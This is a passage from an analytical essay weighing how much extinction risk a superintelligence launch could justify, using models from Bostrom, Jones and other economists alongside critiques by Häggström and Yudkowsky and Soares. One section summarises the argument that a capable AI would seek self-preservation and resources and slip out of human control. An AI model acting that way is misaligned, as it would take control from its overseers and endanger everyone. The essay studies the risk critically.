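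Impatience can also lead people to prefer an earlier launch if they expect life to be much better afterwards. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% annual progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if quality doubles. The improvement needed for this reversal depends on the pace of research. At 1% annual progress and a risk of 80%, the same rise in the discount rate still lengthens the delay, from about 22 to 31 years, if quality doubles. If life became ten times as good, the rise would shorten the delay from about four years to zero.

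### What another thousand years is worth

The argument so far counts a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40, apart from the discount for distance in time. Most people probably don't see it that way. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although their life expectancy would be the same. He represents this with a number, *gamma*, that measures how quickly extra years lose value as a person gets more of them. At a gamma of 0, every year counts equally, and a higher gamma means more caution.

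Bostrom's main figure is 0.26, from health economics studies that mostly imply values between 0.15 and 0.35. He adds it to the model with a 3% discount rate and a doubled quality of life. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the best delay for a starting risk of 50% rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. For a starting risk of 20%, people should wait about a year instead of launching at once. The risk at which it is best to launch falls from about 25% to about 21%. It now varies slightly with the starting risk, because the years people live while waiting affect how much they value further ones. Bostrom also tried a differently shaped curve and got broadly similar delays.

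A simpler calculation, which is not in Bostrom's paper, shows how much the 97% figure depends on gamma. It leaves out discounting, better quality and the option of waiting, and values a life of L remaining years at L^(1 − gamma). The now-or-never threshold is then

**p\* = 1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − gamma)**

The table also gives the highest risk of immediate death that the same person would accept to double their remaining life from 40 to 80 years.

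| Gamma | Acceptable risk for 1,400 years | Acceptable risk for 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 50% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 7% |

For the values of gamma that Bostrom takes from health economics, the threshold stays between 90% and 95%, so on his evidence the result is robust. But the right-hand column gives a reason to doubt that evidence. A person with a gamma of 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of dying today in exchange for 40 extra years, and it is hard to believe that many people would. Someone who would risk only 7% for those years has a gamma of about 0.9 and should refuse a launch with a risk above 30%. The threshold falls to zero as gamma approaches 1. Any figure for gamma is an extrapolation, because nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400.

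The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), doubts that this kind of calculation captures what people want at all. He imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects most people to dismiss the question with an expletive rather than accept even 1%. He hasn't run this survey, but if he is right about the answer, no reasonable value of gamma would make the formula match it. A threshold of 1% requires a gamma of about 0.997, at which 1,400 years are worth barely more than 40. A more natural explanation for such a low threshold is that people care about things besides the length and comfort of their own lives, including what becomes of humanity.

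### Priority to the worst off

Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success. Those who are old or seriously ill may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. He adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations. He doesn't calculate how much earlier the launch should be.

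The result depends on who counts as badly off, and the young are better able to wait. Bostrom rejects the view that the young count as badly off because they have had less life so far. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 of a genetic disease, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

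Bostrom responds more fully to what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This view would undermine most of his case, because the average person in his model is about 30 and has 40 years left, so they would reach 70 without superintelligence. If later years have almost no value, the now-or-never threshold is close to zero unless life also gets better, and only about 50% if it becomes twice as good. He replies that years after 70 seem less valuable today because they often bring illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others suppose, though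 we can infer little from it about the value of a seventh or eighth century of life.

Giving priority to the worst off doesn't clearly support a quick launch, because the result depends on how we judge who is worst off. Bostrom gives more weight to the interests of people who are badly off now. One could instead give most weight to preventing the lives that turn out worst overall. Children who died in a catastrophe would have had some of the shortest lives of all, so this version favours a later and safer launch.

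### The dispute over the 97% figure

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of catastrophe can also represent the expected share of the population that dies at launch. A commenter under the online version illustrated the implication with a deal that would give 3% of humanity another 1,400 years by killing the other 97% now. If the survivors were chosen at random, everyone would have the same life expectancy as in a launch with a 97% risk of extinction, so the simple model treats the two alike. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the deal reprehensible.

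Bostrom answered that it would be "highly misleading" to say that the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. It shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed, and also the declining value of extra years, which he adds in later models. He also gave two reasons to judge the cases differently even if their results were equally good on average. Killing people may be worse than allowing technology to advance, and the draw would leave a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else dead, which people who care about equality of outcomes would find objectionable.

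These replies don't settle the matter. A launch that will probably kill everyone is something people do, so it is not obviously more innocent than the draw. The launch is more equal only because nobody survives if it goes wrong. Only the draw seems monstrous, yet the commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing should prefer it, since the survivors could have children, whereas the launch would probably end the species.

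Häggström anticipated a defence of this kind. He complains that Bostrom can always disown the reckless conclusions as mere calculations from one point of view, and insists that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish that point of view first. But Bostrom states in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and it is fair to judge him on the narrower claim about life expectancy, which is correct if one grants his assumptions about ageing.

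The commenter's challenge also applies to the less extreme numbers in the models that allow for waiting. If the initial risk is 50% and research lowers it by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Life expectancy is then 774 years. Killing a randomly chosen 32% of people at that moment so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would result in the same life expectancy. Someone who would accept the launch but not the killing needs a reason other than life expectancy, such as whether people had agreed to the risk.

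## What growth models say about trading income for extinction risk

Bostrom's case depends on longer lives, and higher incomes enter it only as part of a better quality of life. But stagnation threatens incomes first, so it matters how much risk greater wealth could justify by itself. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones uses two growth models to calculate this. In these models, the acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI would also lengthen their lives.

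Like Bostrom, Jones uses gamma for the curvature of utility, but he applies it to income rather than years of life. When gamma is 1 (log utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, each adds a quarter as much.

### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, but each year it runs carries the same chance of extinction. People choose how long to run it, then switch it off and keep the income they have reached. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

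He starts from a standard figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Call this multiple v. Another year of AI raises consumption by g, here 10%, and costs the yearly risk δ multiplied by v. The gain and the loss both last for the whole future, so its length makes no difference, and people should run the AI until

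**v = g/δ**

Suppose extinction would take from people something they value at v = 6 years' worth of consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss from the first year of AI is 0.06 years' worth of consumption and the gain is 0.10, so AI is worth starting. But as people get richer they have more to lose, so v rises, and they should stop once it reaches 10, when the expected loss equals the gain.

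With log utility, v rises slowly. To get from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a risk of 1% a year is 67%. Under log utility, a 55-fold rise in living standards is therefore worth a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. At higher values of gamma, v reaches 10 much sooner.

| Gamma | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
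|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. Life today is already worth more than that, so people should stop at once, whatever their gamma. The same is true at any yearly risk above about 1.7% (10% divided by 6).

Jones calls the two yearly risks "completely made up", and a different consumption figure is enough to move the line between them. His *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) puts American consumption at $56,000 per person. If a year of life is still valued at $250,000, v falls from 6 to about 4.5. Someone with log utility should then run the AI for about five years even at a yearly risk of 2%, accepting a total risk of 10%. So the model reliably ranks cautious and bold preferences, but nobody should rely on its exact stopping points.

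v also differs between people. At a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would gain from AI even at a yearly risk of 2%. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse at 1%. Jones suggests in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, that poorer countries may therefore be more willing than rich ones to take the risk.

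In the first model, incomes also stop growing as soon as people switch the AI off. Tom Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024) instead allows 2% growth without AI, and lets the risk unfold over time. For a gamma just above 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, the optimal time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15. Another year of AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth to what people would get anyway, and extinction would destroy a richer future. Jones's first result therefore favors accepting so much risk partly because it assumes that nothing else can raise incomes.

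Houlden also considers a six-month pause before people start using the AI, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With 30% growth under AI, the pause raises the value of the future only if gamma is low and people either discount the future lightly or get the larger safety gain. The largest increase is 3.27%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. The pause probably doesn't help people with a high gamma because they run the AI only briefly, so they gain little from making each year safer. He also estimated the best length of pause, but in August 2025 reported an error in the code behind those estimates.

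### A one-time risk and a ceiling on the value of income

Jones's second model is closer to a launch of superhuman AI. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a one-time risk of killing everyone immediately. If catastrophe is valued at 0, the highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of the status quo's value to the value of success.

To find those values, Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each future year, including people not yet born, and discounts later years. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Impatience, births and deaths together produce an effective discount rate, r, of 2%. For any gamma above 1, the value of the future per person, measured in years of today's consumption, is

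**W = (v + k)/r − k/(r + g/k), where k = 1/(γ − 1)**

The first part is what the future would be worth if everyone had infinite income from the start. The second is the value lost because they don't, and this loss shrinks as growth gets faster.

At a gamma of 2, k is 1. With growth of 2%, W is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. With growth of 10%, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. AI that raised growth from 2% to 10% would therefore justify an extinction risk of at most 1 − 325/341.7, or about 4.9%.

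| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite income and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The column for infinite income represents a singularity in which consumption becomes unlimited on the first day. When gamma is 2 or 3, this barely improves on 10% growth, because wellbeing has a ceiling. At a gamma of 2, a year of life at today's average income is worth 6. The value rises to 6.5 if income doubles and to 6.9 if income rises tenfold, but it can never exceed 7. At a gamma of 3, the limit is 6.5.

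Ordinary growth also brings people closer to the ceiling, so a singularity mostly gives them the same gains sooner. Jones told SIEPR that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity". At a gamma of 1.01, by contrast, the ceiling is 106, which leaves room for enormous gains. At 1 or below there is no ceiling, and infinite income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing", and it is a good reason to distrust log utility when the possible gains are so large.

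### Why longer life escapes the ceiling

The thresholds rise steeply if AI also halves mortality, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. At a gamma of 2, the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the value of success becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, which raises the threshold from 4.9% to 29%. Most of the increase comes from lower mortality, since halving mortality without any extra growth would give a threshold of 26%.

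Higher income can improve each year of life only up to the limit, but an additional year adds the full value of a year. Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as "in the same units", since both concern whether people are alive. His thresholds are still far below Bostrom's 97% because he discounts the future and doubles life expectancy, while Bostrom multiplies remaining years by 35.

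Jones sets no separate ceiling on the value of longer life. Unlike Bostrom in his later models, he doesn't apply diminishing returns to additional years. He adds up wellbeing across the population, so a world with twice as many people is twice as good. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, which he admits many people would reject.

The effect of his assumption is clearest when he gives more weight to the future by lowering the discount rate. This makes r 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with AI if mortality halves. A future discounted at 0.05% is worth about eleven times as much as one discounted at 0.55%, so the threshold for infinite income with halved mortality rises to 91%, even at a gamma of 3. If mortality stays the same, the extra weight on the future instead lowers the threshold at a gamma of 3 from 2.6% to 0.9%.

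Much of the value behind the 91% comes from extra people. Birth rates in the model don't change, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones checks this with an example in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. Without discounting, doubling lifespans would still justify a risk of up to 50%.

The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tests how much Jones's results depend on valuing population in proportion to its size. If AI raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year, Jones's method would accept a 52% risk of extinction. If each extra person added less value than the last, the acceptable risk would be 36% with a logarithmic curve and 8% with one that has more steeply diminishing returns. harsimony also notes that under the proportional rule, fast enough population growth would justify certain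 extinction, which cannot be right. Citing Jones for the claim that longer lives justify a risk of 25 to 30% therefore means accepting his way of counting people.

### What stagnation adds

Jones's second model assumes 2% growth without AI. In his earlier work on falling population, he found that living standards could level off instead. He doesn't combine the two papers, but setting growth without AI to zero in his formula does so. At a gamma of 2, the value of the status quo falls from 325 to 300, and the threshold becomes 1 − 300/341.7, or 12%.

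The next table gives the threshold with 2% growth in the status quo and with no growth. All the zero-growth figures and the whole row for a gamma of 1.5 are new calculations.

| Gamma | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% → 44% | 57% → 63% |
| 1.5 | 10% → 19% | 34% → 40% |
| 2 | 4.9% → 12% | 29% → 34% |
| 3 | 1.9% → 7% | 26.5% → 30% |

Stagnation more than doubles the growth-only threshold at a gamma of 2 and nearly quadruples it at 3, but the threshold starts very low. Stagnation would change the decision of someone with a gamma of 2 who cared only about income if they put the risk between about 5% and 12%. Above 12%, they should refuse the bet even if the alternative is permanent stagnation. Even infinite income would raise the threshold only to 14%, or to 8% at a gamma of 3.

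In every row, halving mortality raises the threshold by more than stagnation does. When gamma is 2 or more, halving mortality accounts for nearly all of the willingness to accept large risks. This weakens the argument from stagnation as its supporters usually present it, because the gamble is attractive mainly for the lower mortality, not for avoiding the loss of rising incomes.

Stagnation in medicine would matter much more. If ordinary research would halve mortality just as soon as AI would, AI would offer only faster growth, and the threshold would be about 4% at a gamma of 2 with 2% growth in the status quo. If all progress stopped without AI, including medical progress, the threshold would be 34%. Evidence that medicine will stop advancing would therefore support the argument more than evidence that incomes will stop growing.

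Falling incomes would also make a larger difference than flat ones. If consumption per person shrank by 1% a year without AI, the growth-only threshold at a gamma of 2 would be about 27%. Jones's population model gives no reason to expect incomes to fall. Hanson's more pessimistic view makes a decline more plausible, but he does not estimate how fast it would be.

### Whether the ceiling is real

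In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell challenges the idea that wellbeing has a fixed ceiling. He imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that more horses make people better off only up to a limit, and might conclude that people were already close to the best possible life. Yet a middle-class person today seems better off than anyone could be with only horses, however many.

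In Trammell's model, each product has its own ceiling, and no amount of one product can fully replace another. The overall ceiling therefore rises with the number of products. Only new kinds of product raise it, since a loaf twice the size adds nothing that two ordinary loaves couldn't provide. In the abstract of his paper on the subject, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that standard models "arbitrarily understate the welfare benefits of growth".

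If he is right, the low thresholds Jones finds for income should be higher. If AI doubled the range of products and made people rich enough to enjoy them fully, then at a gamma of 2 the ceiling would rise from 7 to 14, and the threshold with no change in mortality would rise from 7% to 54%. The zero-growth test would also understate the harm of stagnation, because a world without innovation would have no new products.

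Trammell supports his view partly with financial data. People avoid risky investments as if extra money quickly became less useful to them, but they save for a richer future as if it didn't. New products could explain this, because they would give people more to spend their money on later. But he acknowledges other explanations, such as changing habits and competition with richer neighbours. The evidence also doesn't show how many important new products AI would bring. He gives a good reason not to treat 5% as a firm limit, but he does not establish a higher one.

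Other economists arrive at much lower thresholds for acceptable extinction risk than Jones. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare 1.75% growth without AI to growth of up to 40% with it. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their threshold is 45% with log utility, but only 0.28% at a gamma of 1.5, a value of gamma they regard as realistic, and about 0.001% at a gamma of 2. (Their text mistakenly gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%; their table has 0.0028.)

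The difference comes mainly from how they value life. Jones chooses his ceiling so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption against a minimum at which life is worth no more than death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. The 47,000 appears to be annual consumption in dollars, with the minimum set at one dollar. At that ratio, a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption if gamma is 1.5 and about 47,000 years if gamma is 2, both far more than anyone's behavior implies.

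Jones's figure of six would put the threshold at about 16% for a gamma of 1.5 and 8% for a gamma of 2, with their other assumptions unchanged. Their near-zero limits are therefore poor evidence against accepting some risk for higher income. Their log-utility results are more useful as a warning, because with the same growth and discount rates, log utility would justify developing AI even if it were certain to kill everyone 42 years after taking over. Few people would accept that bargain, which adds to the case for a gamma above 1.

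### How much to spend on lowering the risk

The thresholds compare AI at a given risk with no AI. In his 2025 paper, Jones instead assumes that AI will come and asks how much the United States should pay to make it safer. Using the same value of life, $10 million, he calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He adds that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

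In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Half of that risk is avoidable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Counting only people alive today, he finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If he adds one future generation, the figure rises to 29.5%.

Because the true values are unknown, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with an extinction risk from 0 to 2% and wide ranges for the other assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities that the spending would be worthwhile. Gilson (2026) reports that 1% of American GDP is more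 than $310 billion a year and that Jones thinks the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The calculation appears to contain an error that makes these amounts too high. Jones seems to have compared the value of a life with a single year's income, although people pay the cost in each of the ten years. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In the main example, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. If all ten years count, the main example doesn't justify any spending, and the initial risk would have to be above roughly 2.4% to justify some.

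Jones's case for spending at least 1% of GDP can survive this correction, but only if the money reduces risk by more than he assumes. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost each American about $8,600. At $10 million a life, that is worth paying if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly a twelfth of a 1% risk. In his main example, the same money would remove only about a thirtieth of the risk. But that example assumes that a year of American GDP, some $30 trillion, would remove just a quarter of the risk, and the first few hundred billion dollars of safety research could easily achieve more.

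## The case for refusing the bet

Bostrom's 2026 calculations leave out people not yet born, and Jones's give less weight to generations further in the future. If future people counted in full, almost any delay that lowered the risk of extinction would be worthwhile. Other critics reject the bet even if only people alive now count. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is almost certain to fail, and Häggström argues that nobody may place it without asking everyone else.

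### What a delay costs if future people count

The best-known argument for putting safety ahead of speed comes from Bostrom himself. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if an advanced civilisation settled the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own. It contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

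Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He defines an *existential risk* as a threat to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to limit its potential permanently and drastically.

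He doesn't show the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years and each year is worth the same, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of its value, which is about what we gain by raising the chance of survival by one percentage point.

Ten million years is the longest delay that such a gain would justify, but the best delay depends on how fast research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's 2026 model for existing people, a year of waiting is a large loss because 2.5% of them die during it. If all future people count and the future lasts a billion years, a year of waiting loses only a billionth of the total. When research lowers the risk by 10% a year, it is then best to launch once the risk has fallen to about one in a hundred million, instead of at 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes about 170 years instead of 9.4.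 If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, the best wait is about 1,500 years, whereas the model for existing people favours launching at once.

These waits are new calculations and assume that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that includes other dangers. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose war, engineered diseases and other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch would end them. With 10% annual progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk is just under 1%. That wait is much shorter than 170 years, but still four times as long as the best wait for people alive today.

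Counting future people therefore reverses Bostrom's 2026 result, but he has not changed his mind. He wrote in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should care about speed as well as safety, because people alive today must survive long enough to enjoy the benefits. On that view, future people hardly affect the balance, because a different choice would change who is born rather than make any particular future person better off. The 2026 models quantify this argument. Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal view in the same paper, but he left it out to save space and says he may never write that analysis.

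The ten-million-year figure is disputable because it assumes that humanity will last a very long time if it survives the present danger. According to a *Summary* of *High Risk, Low Reward*, a paper that disputes such figures, removing all of this century's extinction risk is worth at most as much as the century itself. If the risk is high in every century, the future will probably be short, and if it is low, there is little to remove. At a constant risk of 10% per century, humanity can expect about nine more centuries, so lowering this century's risk by one point is worth about ten years of civilisation instead of ten million.

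This objection is weaker if the danger is temporary. Bostrom expects a well-aligned superintelligence to protect people from other threats. If it did, a safe launch could secure a very long future. That is a reason to build superintelligence eventually, but also to make sure the launch succeeds.

### The exception for permanent stagnation

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers more than extinction, and his later classification lists permanent stagnation as a type of existential catastrophe. If people lived comfortably on Earth but never developed the technology to settle other stars, they would lose nearly all of the future he describes. If permanent stagnation is the alternative to launching, the impersonal view supports the bet after all.

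Counting future people may support the bet even more strongly than the person-affecting view does. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) quotes Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. The supercluster could hold ten million times that number at once. In the threshold formula, permanent stagnation would therefore be worth almost as little as extinction, and the acceptable risk of catastrophe would be close to 100%.

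That result assumes that stagnation would certainly be permanent. Suppose instead that it has a probability s of lasting forever and would otherwise end within a few thousand years. The status quo is then worth about (1 − s) times as much as success, and launching now is better than never launching only if

**p < s**

The acceptable risk of catastrophe is thus roughly the probability that stagnation would never end. If that probability is 5%, so is the threshold.

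A thousand-year pause in innovation loses one-millionth of a billion-year future, so avoiding it would justify an extinction risk of at most one in a million. Hanson expects innovation to resume after some centuries, so on the impersonal view his forecast gives almost no support to the bet unless civilisation might collapse permanently during the pause.

The exception also depends on a particular view of what matters. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for discussing extinction and stagnation separately, because extinction is a disaster under many more moral theories than stagnation is. Someone can believe that human extinction would be terrible without believing that a contented humanity confined to one planet would be nearly as bad. Avoiding permanent stagnation justifies an enormous risk only for those who, like Bostrom in 2003, value the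 future roughly in proportion to the number of good lives in it.

### Near-certain failure

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, can reject the bet without counting future people. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it. Developers train AI instead of designing it piece by piece, so they cannot choose exactly what it will pursue. Whatever its goals, a sufficiently capable AI would probably have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, and people would be in its way. If the first attempt went wrong, no one would survive to learn from it.

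Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are certain that humanity would die but do not claim to know how, according to the Publishers Weekly review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong adds that the prediction applies only to superintelligence built under roughly present conditions, with techniques close to today's. The reviewer agrees with the thesis but would say that everyone "probably" dies.

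That "probably" matters because the number of years success would bring is irrelevant only if failure is certain. At a 99% risk, a launch that gave survivors 1,400 years, which Bostrom considers a conservative figure, would yield 14 years on average, fewer than the 40 people already have. If success brought more than 4,000 years, the launch would be the better bet on life expectancy alone. With Bostrom's gamma of 0.26, that threshold rises to roughly 20,000 years. Someone who is nearly certain of failure therefore has a strong case for refusing, but the case still depends on how much another few thousand years are worth.

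The case for refusing also depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk. In Bostrom's model, even if the risk starts at 99%, the best delay for people now alive is only about 16 years if research lowers the risk by 10% a year, and about 35 years if it lowers it by 1% a year. A high risk today therefore does not by itself justify a ban lasting generations. Anyone who wants such a ban must also either believe that research will hardly reduce the risk for decades, or care about more than the lifespans of people now alive.

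The Lawfare review judges the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could really overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Bostrom also thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a high enough risk outweighs the reward, and Bostrom's own formula gives the same result, but whether the risk is that high remains in dispute.

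### A ban with no end date

Penguin's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the book as a call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. Bostrom describes the proposal as a treaty with no end date, under which nations would enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms.

Yet Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a delay that Bostrom takes to be very long. They suggest that a team of people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence could help humanity build it safely. So they accept the goal but refuse to bet on reaching it with present techniques. They also reject the premise that the only alternative to the bet is stagnation, since they hope to create researchers who could make a later attempt succeed.

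Bostrom worries that a ban of this kind would never end. Under strict global enforcement, development could not continue in any country. Those in charge might also keep finding reasons to wait. If they were never very old or very sick, each new group could reasonably prefer a few more decades of safety research. A permanent ban that kept humanity from ever reaching its potential would be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

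The p < s rule applies to this danger if s is the chance that a ban would become permanent and cost humanity its long-term future. Suppose s is 50%. Someone who puts p, the risk of an immediate launch, at 95% should still prefer the ban, even if they care only about the size of the future. Someone who puts p at 10% should prefer the launch if those are the only options. Even a real danger of permanent relinquishment therefore doesn't justify an immediate launch for people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the risk.

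### Consent to a shared risk

Häggström begins with a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger, two close relatives and the driver. Most people would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. Unlike Altman, the driver asked the passengers first. The possible benefits of AI are far greater than five minutes saved, but the possible loss is also far greater than four deaths, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk.

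In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker objects that people endanger others every day without asking, by driving to work or passing on the flu. He concludes that imposing a risk of death cannot be wrong in itself, so the argument has to depend on how large the risk is. Häggström partly agrees. He would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance that a new model ends civilisation, which he thinks is smaller than the chance that he starts a global disaster by crossing a street. But traffic differs from superintelligence in that drivers follow laws that the public can change, and no driver is likely to kill everyone.

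Häggström then considers what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a *Faust parameter*, the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson's is 2%. Häggström does not state his own, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

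Since people's limits differ, somebody has to decide whose limit counts. In medicine, the patient decides, and a surgeon may not operate without informed consent. Häggström doubts that this rule can govern technologies that affect everyone, because almost no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that without a veto, individuals could not opt out, so it would be wrong to speak of informed consent.

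Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He thinks such consent would be necessary even without any danger of extinction, because successful AI would transform work and society. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he says that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He calls this informed consent, but it is weaker than the standard he discussed in 2025, because the people who lost the vote would still face the risk.

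His argument is persuasive against a company or government that acts alone, but it doesn't show that the bet itself is wrong, because a majority might accept the bet. A vote also couldn't settle the argument from *Astronomical Waste*, since future people cannot take part. Häggström has some sympathy for that argument but now considers it an "impractical detour". He asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now when AI may kill everyone by 2030.

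### Whether the 2026 paper is policy advice

Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and finds this "shockingly elitist". He also fears that policymakers will take the paper as advice despite Bostrom's disclaimer.

In the discussion under the paper, Bostrom defended studying one part of ethics at a time. He suggested that the person-affecting view might have a place in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different ethical views hold seats and none decides alone. On consent, he replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but may still want someone to analyse the options. Similar analysis can inform a decision about AI, whoever ought to make it.

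That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of how he presents it. The abstract makes the comparison with surgery without qualification, although the comparison is much less convincing once future generations count. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper without its caveats, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said that he had "no comparative advantage" in staying on message. Häggström offers no evidence that policymakers have misused the paper, but his worry is reasonable, and Bostrom largely concedes it.

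### What people want besides a longer life

Häggström's deeper objection is that Bostrom misdescribes the interests of the people he does count. Many of these people care about what happens after their own deaths. Häggström considers it a kind of paternalism to reply that they are confused and would, on reflection, want a longer life above all. He will not accept that paternalism when the proposed bet on superhuman AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone.

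Bostrom discusses concern for others, but mainly for people who are already alive. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a grandchild may want an earlier one for her grandmother's, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Nothing similar cancels a wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have preferences about future generations, but he leaves them out of his models.

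How much difference would they make? Suppose someone values the survival of humanity as much as K extra years of their own life, and humanity survives unless the launch fails. The now-or-never threshold becomes

**p\* = (1,400 − 40) / (1,400 + K)**

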